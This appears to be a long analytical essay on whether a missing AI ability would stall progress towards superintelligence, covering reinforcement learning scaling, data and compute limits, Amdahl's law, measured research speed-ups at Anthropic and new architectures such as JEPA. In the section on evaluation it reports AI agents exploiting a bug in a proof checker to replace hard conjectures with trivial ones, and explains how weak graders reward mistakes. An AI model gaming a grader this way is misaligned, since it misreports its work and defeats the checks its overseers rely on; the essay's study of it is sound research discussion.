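Scientists usually have to test their ideas through experiments or observations, while mathematicians can test theirs by thinking. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, but astronomers couldn't convincingly measure how the Sun's gravity bends starlight until a solar eclipse in 1919. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of delay the embodied bottleneck. An AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but chemical reactions and living cells would take as long as before. Simulations can replace some experiments, but not those on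 systems as complicated as a new organism or the weather over long periods.

Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking three months to run and another three to plan and analyze. The project would take five years. If AI reduced the planning and analysis time to zero, it would still take two and a half years. If the AI also chose experiments well enough to need only four, it would take one year.

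Laboratories can also run many experiments at once, but this doesn't help when each result determines what to try next. A trial that counts heart attacks over five years still takes five years, even if many other trials run at the same time.

Such delays affect AI research less because most of its experiments run on computers. But Genewein and colleagues note that artificial researchers would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, and that factories would still need time to make better chips.

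## Can more compute, data and reinforcement learning make up for weak abilities?

An ability that improves slowly with scale can still arrive soon if developers increase their inputs fast enough. Suppose a skill needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's models use. Reaching that level could take three years or thirty, depending on how long developers can keep multiplying their chips, training data and budgets. Much of the recent debate concerns reinforcement learning, which developers have scaled up faster than anything else.

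### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to give better answers of a given length and to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. A longer chain of thought takes more inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses to answer. A developer pays for the training once but pays for the extra inference compute every time someone uses the model.

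Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, with the older Claude model that Anthropic probably built it from. The gains are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
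| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to training alone. But even with its hidden reasoning switched off, the new model wrote about twice as much as the old one, so their estimate for training included some of the benefit of longer answers.

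Ord's split is better at describing costs than at explaining what caused the gains. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the larger gain required both the training and the longer answers.

### What further steps would cost

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, which is also typical of other models and benchmarks. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that, at that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold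 increase.

Ord also estimates that matching the gain from pretraining between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning.

At first, developers could still scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total compute used for training, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The DeepMind group says some developers now use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

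Ord thinks a further million-fold increase in compute is infeasible. For xAI's Grok 4, which used 200,000 chips, it would mean replacing each chip with five new data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. But this comparison assumes that chips and algorithms don't improve. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would increase a million-fold in six years.

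Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is also limited. The figure is based on a few points read from OpenAI's charts, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. In one set of experiments, a better training method made the curve more than twice as steep as a standard method did, though these experiments used far less compute than o1.

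Epoch AI also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI later estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in less than two years.

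These price falls may overstate the progress. Small models that learn from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues add that price competition accounts for some of the drop in prices. They also think today's models have limited room to improve by reasoning for longer, because performance levels off fairly quickly.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, with scaling's contribution to AI progress falling by perhaps half, though he allowed that developers might find new things to scale. Part of his case has already weakened. He wrote in 2025 that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining losses fell much faster in 2026.

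### Where reinforcement learning levels off

The charts that Ord used look like straight lines, but no score can rise above 100 per cent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted S-shaped curves to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the model's score after training with compute C, and R₀ is its score before.
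- A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 1, a model trained with ten times M has made 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points. But the ceiling depends on the training method, so a plateau may be a reason to change the method rather than evidence of a permanent limit. A method that improves a model quickly at first can have a lower ceiling than a slower one.

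A ceiling is also hard to detect early in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve that levels off and one that rises endlessly to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed close to the rising curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

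### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it already has, pretraining limits what more reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this was true of the methods then in use. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was right.

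An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

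Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them.

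Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen before. These problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. More reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable on them but did not increase the number they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations extended the range of problems they could solve, even to those with 15 to 20. Starting with problems of 17 to 20 operations worked much less well.

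The problems must be neither too easy nor too hard because of how models are usually trained. The model attempts a problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 16 attempts in a group 99.8 per cent of the time.

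A few solutions from a teacher model can help a model get past this point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that were at the edge of each model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. However, the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, and a frontier developer may have no better model to use as a teacher.

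The newest results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues gave a model 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training raised its success on a planning task from 34 to 51 per cent but lowered it on a mathematics competition. In a separate test, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used it.

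Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning emerged only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changed what models wrote but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

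Whether an ability is strictly new may not matter much for a forecast. If nobody can check 1,000 proofs, a model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts is of little use, and making it succeed nearly every time could transform a field. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct answer after an astronomical number of attempts. It matters more that reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on, so if pretraining leaves a model with no trace of an ability, 1,000 times more of the same reinforcement learning is unlikely to supply it.

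### The evaluation problem

Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score the model's work, and Genewein and colleagues worry that there will be none for superhuman work. Human experts can't supply the right answers to problems they can't solve, and they would be far too slow to judge millions of attempts.

Even a good grader can fail when the problems are hard. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and the grader accepts every correct solution but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would accept 100 correct solutions and 999 wrong ones. About ten out of every eleven rewards would go to wrong answers, so training would mostly teach the model to produce mistakes that the grader misses.

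Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents exploited a grader in this way. Researchers had asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

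Developers could have AI systems write new tests as fast as models master the old ones, or have models compete against each other, so that their opponents get stronger as they improve. They could also reward progress on open scientific problems. Such progress is harder to fake, but the feedback is slow and infrequent. None of these methods yet provides a practical test of general superhuman ability.

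The problem would be less serious if training on tasks that are easy to check also improved work that is hard to check. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many tasks in other fields, one model got better and the other got worse. Ord argues in the discussion with Tremlett that benchmarks have therefore become a poorer guide to abilities that nobody tests. If he is right, X could be an ability that hardly improves while most published scores rise.

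### When the text runs out

Pretraining doesn't need a grader, but it needs a lot of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the amount of text should double each year. Starting from 30 trillion tokens, training runs would need 300 trillion in a little over three years.

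*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate in which an imaginary sceptic says that high-quality text will run out in 2024, and that an AI able to write scientific papers would need 100,000 times more data than exists. Patel gave a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right about language models. OpenAI's models reached lower losses in 2026, which suggests that a lack of text has not stopped pretraining from improving, although OpenAI's figures don't show how much of its training data came from people.

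Developers can add text that models write, known as synthetic data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, and the results gradually degenerated, partly because rare information disappeared. If a fact comes up in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. If it does, a later model trained only on that sample cannot recover the fact.

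Few developers would train a model this way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the damage stayed limited when they kept the original human data and added the synthetic text to it. Developers can also select the best output. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 and software identifies the correct solution, developers can use that solution to train the next model to do something the first could not do reliably. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, which used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen on its own, then trained the network to choose those moves.

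Like reinforcement learning, synthetic data therefore works best where answers are easy to check. A model can use it to practice algebra endlessly, but not to learn what happened in an unrecorded meeting or how an untested drug affects the liver. Video, simulations and conversations with users can supply some of the missing information. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data is more likely to slow progress than to stop it. That seems right for mathematics and software but less certain for fields where new data comes from slow experiments.

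### Chips and money

The estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year combines three trends. According to Genewein and colleagues, each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The DeepMind group's figures for chips and spending imply faster growth, of 3.75-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly gains from algorithms, the 2.5-fold rate would increase effective compute about 7.5-fold a year.

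Growth in spending is the trend least likely to last. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts the year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion is about 1.8 times what the four spent in 2025. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for three more years, it would reach about $11.6 trillion, more than a third of annual US output.

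The companies have promised to keep building for now. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that these four and Oracle have made more than $3 trillion in future commitments, including some leases that last up to 30 years. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. They can borrow the difference, but lenders will eventually expect the investments to produce revenue.

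OpenAI has argued that more compute will bring in more revenue, because its compute and revenue have both roughly tripled each year. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord replied that this is probably largely because growing revenue has allowed the company to buy more compute. If so, a company that suddenly bought ten times as many chips would have no reason to expect ten times the sales.

### How long a thousandfold increase would take

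If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, an ability that needs 1,000 times more will arrive in three years. If spending stops growing but chips and algorithms keep improving, the DeepMind group's figures imply growth of at least fourfold a year, and the same ability will take about five years, only two years longer. If algorithms also stopped improving and only cheaper chips added to growth, it would take 17 years.

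The effect of a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning or inference compute depends on the ability. By Ord's figures, 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning would raise a typical benchmark score from 20 to about 65 per cent, and 1,000 times as much inference compute would raise the same score beyond 80 per cent, unless it levelled off first. Neither increase would supply a missing ability that doesn't improve with scale.

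### Slower growth in compute and longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Slower growth in compute therefore does double damage, and the time horizon's growth rate changes in proportion:

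future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If growth in compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would take twice as long to double. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's projections, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

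The projected dates already look too late for the easier milestone of month-long tasks. METR roughly estimated the time horizon of the best model in February 2026 at 14.5 hours, which is about three and a half doublings short of a working month. If the time horizon kept doubling every four or five months, agents would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. The slowdown could still delay progress on tasks that take a year or need high reliability.

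The model also assumes that a shortage of compute rather than researchers limits progress in algorithms. To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off somewhat at the top. That test doesn't show how much having more researchers would help. If AI systems could find better algorithms without larger experiments, slower growth in compute would delay progress less than the model predicts.

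## Would one missing ability hold up the rest of AI progress?

Even if AI never gains a missing ability from more computing power, it can still get much better at everything else. The third premise of the stall argument is that this would not be enough, because tools, other strengths and a greater volume of work cannot substitute for the missing ability. Economists call such an obstacle a weak link, meaning that the slowest part of a job sets the pace for the rest.

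### The arithmetic of a weak link

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why extra processors bring a computer less and less benefit if they can't share all of its work. The formula now called Amdahl's law also fits a research project in which AI takes over only part of the work:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

- f is the share of the original working time that AI can take over.
- s is how many times faster than people AI does that share.

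Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work 100 times faster. The AI takes 0.9 hours and people still take 10, so the project takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 10 hours of human work, so the project could run at most 10 times faster.

| Share of work AI can do | AI 10× faster | AI 100× faster | AI infinitely fast |
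|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Suppose AI already does its share of a project ten times faster than people, who do the rest. If its share is half the work, making it another ten times faster barely speeds up the project. If its share is 99 per cent, the same improvement makes the whole project more than five times faster.

The formula supports the critics less than it seems to. People already have the abilities that models are supposed to lack, so they can keep supplying X at their present pace. A missing ability therefore limits how much AI can speed up research, but it doesn't make research slower than it is today. If X took up 10 per cent of the work, researchers could still do a decade's work in a little over a year. AI would bring almost no speed-up only if nearly all of the work depended on X.

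However, the formula ignores the time spent passing work back and forth. Suppose the AI gets stuck 40 times during the 100-hour project, and each time a person needs 15 minutes to work out what it has done so far. That adds 10 hours, and the speed-up falls from about 9 to less than 5. An ability that people must supply briefly in every task can therefore slow a project more than one that they supply all at once.

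### Ways around the weak part

Teams can also change how they work. If a model reads charts badly, a laboratory can save its results as tables. Even very wasteful methods become worthwhile when labour is fast and cheap. Suppose the team in the example can replace half of its 10 human hours with a method that takes ten times as much work, all of which AI can do. Those five human hours become 50 hours of AI work, which the AI finishes in half an hour. The project now takes 6.4 hours, for a speed-up of about 16.

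Poor research taste might matter less for the same reason. If an expert picks a successful idea one time in five and a model one time in 50, the model needs ten times as many experiments to find one. A laboratory could run that many if each took an hour on a few chips, but not if each were a full-scale training run.

Some people who expect superintelligence soon go further and argue that models don't need X, and only have to become good enough at AI research to help find a design that has it. Such a model could do this even if it were clumsy, expensive and unsuitable for most jobs. It might write its own practice tasks and retrain itself on them, as engineers now do for it. The stronger objection that Sarma and colleagues describe, that models can't make the necessary conceptual leaps, directly challenges this argument. How much AI has sped up research inside the laboratories so far is some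 evidence about who is right.

### Counting code at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used an eightfold rise in code output to test the weak-link argument. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on work such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If that other work were a strict bottleneck, extra code would be useless without more of it. Researchers would then shift time away from coding, and their output of both kinds could at most double. The eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, if the new lines are worth as much as the old ones and researchers spend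 their time sensibly.

A standard economic model, in which more code can partly make up for less of the other work, gives this estimate:

U = M^β

Here U is the growth in a researcher's total output, M is the growth in code, and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other.

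The value of the new code is much less certain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same task, about the middle of that range, a version of Kwa's model that treats important and unimportant code separately gives a U of roughly 2. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as an elaborate display of a project's tasks. One commenter on Kwa's LessWrong note said that AI makes product ideas easier to test, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

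Research also takes compute, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows as labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast.

Staff surveys give higher figures but are less reliable. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its own staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, that the company would be equally happy without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial, which used the much weaker tools of early 2025, developers thought AI had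 made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that they examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

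METR estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

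The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from released models alone could be read as a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That reading is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included.

A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, this means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

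Under Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 1.8 reveals little about the limit, because very different situations could produce it. AI could be doing 44 per cent of the work instantly, half the work ten times faster than people, or 99 per cent of the work only 1.8 times faster. In the first case, faster AI would bring no further gain unless it could take on more of the work, whereas in the last, faster AI could still bring large gains.

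METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. And the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a missing ability such as research taste would show up least.

Anthropic was more cautious in its own published account, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, but its confidence interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6. The rough size of the effect is better established, because Kwa's calculation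 from code reached a similar figure by a different method.

### Whether improvement can feed on itself

If AI speeds up AI research, that research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it makes progress faster and faster, the result is an intelligence explosion, which would bring superintelligence much sooner and perhaps also the design that current AI is missing.

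*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three stages: better AI does more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than expected. At the second stage, a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute rules out the view that extra labour is useless unless compute keeps up with it. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later, and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion may or may not happen.

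The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Suppose an outside advance makes AI 10 per cent better. In a loop just strong enough to sustain itself, the better AI would produce another 10 per cent improvement, then another, without end. In a loop a fifth as strong, it would produce 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and so on, for a total gain of 12.5 per cent, including the original 10. AI would help to improve itself, but people would still have to supply most of the advances.

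Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If a simple power law connects these two figures, each tenfold increase in tokens came with about 25 per cent more experiments. But we can't infer the shape of a curve from two figures, and the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Experiments need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply can't run many more of them however many tokens its researchers use. The researchers might choose better experiments instead, which wouldn't raise the number they run.

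Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that claim, at least for Anthropic, although Naam objects that the company redacted the most compelling evidence. The report does not refute his main argument, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research. He adds that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with maintaining the present pace, which suggests that part of the gain only offsets the work getting harder.

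Hyperbolic growth, the most extreme version, is harder still to achieve. Genewein and colleagues describe it as growth whose rate keeps rising and would in theory reach infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time between generations of AI to fall rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. If every generation takes at least a month, because a model needs that long to train, at most about a dozen fit into a year, though progress could still be very fast.

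### Work inside the companies

Naam's third essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts with records of how well models do real research work. His figures imply that the models' time horizons for an 80 per cent success rate are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

If researchers have to step in about every quarter of an hour, they could lose a lot of time to the handovers described above. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15 per cent of them were, a model would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which would shorten the measured horizon a great deal. Anthropic's models may also be better at this kind of work than the two companies' models. Even so, these figures are a good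 reason not to assume that benchmark horizons describe how models perform in a researcher's daily work.

The benchmark estimates are also indirect. Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons, and he discusses the objection that the index may be the wrong measure. The choice of scale matters because if every few points on an index double the length of task a model can finish, steady growth on the index is exponential growth in task length. A chart that plots ever larger inputs against index points will then seem to show severely diminishing returns, although each extra point might be worth far more than the last. Calculations that follow the whole loop from better AI back to better AI suffer less from this problem because they begin and end on the same scale.

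### What large numbers of agents can do

The other possible substitute for the missing ability is a larger number of AI agents. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether.

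Running more copies of a model may not make up for a missing ability, because the copies share its weaknesses. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but no number of attempts will help if it can never solve the problem. A group of about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which suggests that large numbers of agents can help solve very hard problems, at least where software can check the answer. The result doesn't show how many of the agents were needed.

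One of Naam's charts extends the measured curves to a billion agents and shows gains orders of magnitude below those assumed in studies that predict an explosion. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because his companion chart stops at 100 agents, and reaching a billion means extending the curves across seven more powers of ten. He also sets each curve's gain from one agent to ten equal to one unit, so the chart compares the shapes of the curves but doesn't show how much the first ten agents helped. A system whose success rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent gets the same value at ten agents as one that rises from 10 to 60. Success rates also have to flatten as they approach 100 per cent, even if more agents would be useful on harder problems.

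Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about how much work AI could do. If recent trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold, enough to replace each AI running today with more copies than there are people. To meet their threshold for superintelligence, AI would have to do in perhaps one year what 30,000 experts do in ten, or about 300,000 years of work. A million human-level systems running 100 times as fast as people would do 100 million years of work in a year. Each would also have the equivalent of a century to think, enough for even long chains of reasoning.

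The DeepMind group's claim is convincing as far as the volume of work is concerned. But progress can be ten times faster only if anything the systems can't speed up, whether X or waiting for an experiment, takes at most 10 per cent of the original time.

If AI systems lack an ability, using more of them helps only when the work can be divided into parts that don't need that ability. No single engineer can design an airliner, but a company can, because it splits the job into pieces its engineers can manage. By contrast, a thousand people who can't read Japanese are no better at reading a Japanese letter than one of them. Nobody has shown whether inventing new scientific concepts is more like designing the airliner or reading the letter.

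### A stall, uneven progress or no delay

A missing ability would stall AI progress in general only if it were needed throughout AI research and people could not supply it fast enough. The measured speed-ups are evidence against this for research that improves today's models. They are weaker evidence about the search for a new design, which is far less well specified and may depend more on the disputed abilities.

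A missing ability would delay superintelligence in the full sense, which requires excellence across nearly all cognitive work, but AI's effects could still be enormous. AI could prove theorems and write nearly all software while people still chose research directions, ran physical experiments and dealt with unfamiliar problems at work. Even if AI couldn't speed up tasks that take half of all research time, automating the rest could allow ten years of progress in five. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, and doubts that society could cope with that. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and is transforming research jobs, but doesn't expect a sudden takeoff.

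A missing ability would cause no delay if superintelligence didn't need it, or if models helped to supply it before its absence mattered. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck emerges as AI does more of the work, and a doubling of speed doesn't establish this. But a laboratory could avoid a delay without automating everything, as long as its models and researchers together found the missing design while the rest of AI was still improving.

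## How long would a new kind of model take, and what does that do to forecasts?

If models lack an ability that superintelligence needs, the delay depends on how soon someone builds a design that has it. Several candidates already exist, and investors have put billions of dollars into them. They address different weaknesses, so the delay also depends on which weakness turns out to matter.

### Predicting summaries instead of raw data

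LeCun thinks that predicting raw data wastes effort on details that are both unpredictable and unimportant. A model that had to predict every pixel in a video of a tree on a windy day would spend most of its effort on leaves. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what comes next. An encoder network E turns the current frame x into a list of numbers, and does the same with a later frame y. A predictor network P then guesses the later list from the earlier one and the robot's action a. Training reduces this error:

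error = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

The robot plans by trying different actions in the predictor and picking the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of its goal.

This training can easily fail. If the encoder produces the same list for every frame, every prediction is right but the model has learned nothing. Researchers have needed a series of delicate fixes to prevent this collapse. French Tech Journal, which follows LeCun's company AMI Labs, calls JEPA systems "notoriously fragile" to build. LeWorldModel, a 2026 paper from LeCun's research team, replaces most of the fixes with one extra term that keeps the lists spread out. Its model has only about 15 million parameters.

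Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that a robot arm controlled by the model could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but LeCun wants such systems to plan whole projects.

Long plans are much harder to make because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length. If a robot has four possible moves at each step, there are about 10^60 plans of 100 steps. Splitting the plan into ten stages of ten steps leaves about a million options per stage, or ten million in all. In October 2026 researchers linked to AMI Labs published a JEPA that plans in this way. French Tech Journal (2026) reports that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it subgoals. With three levels, the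 success rate at steering a simulated robot through a maze rose from 18 to 73 per cent.

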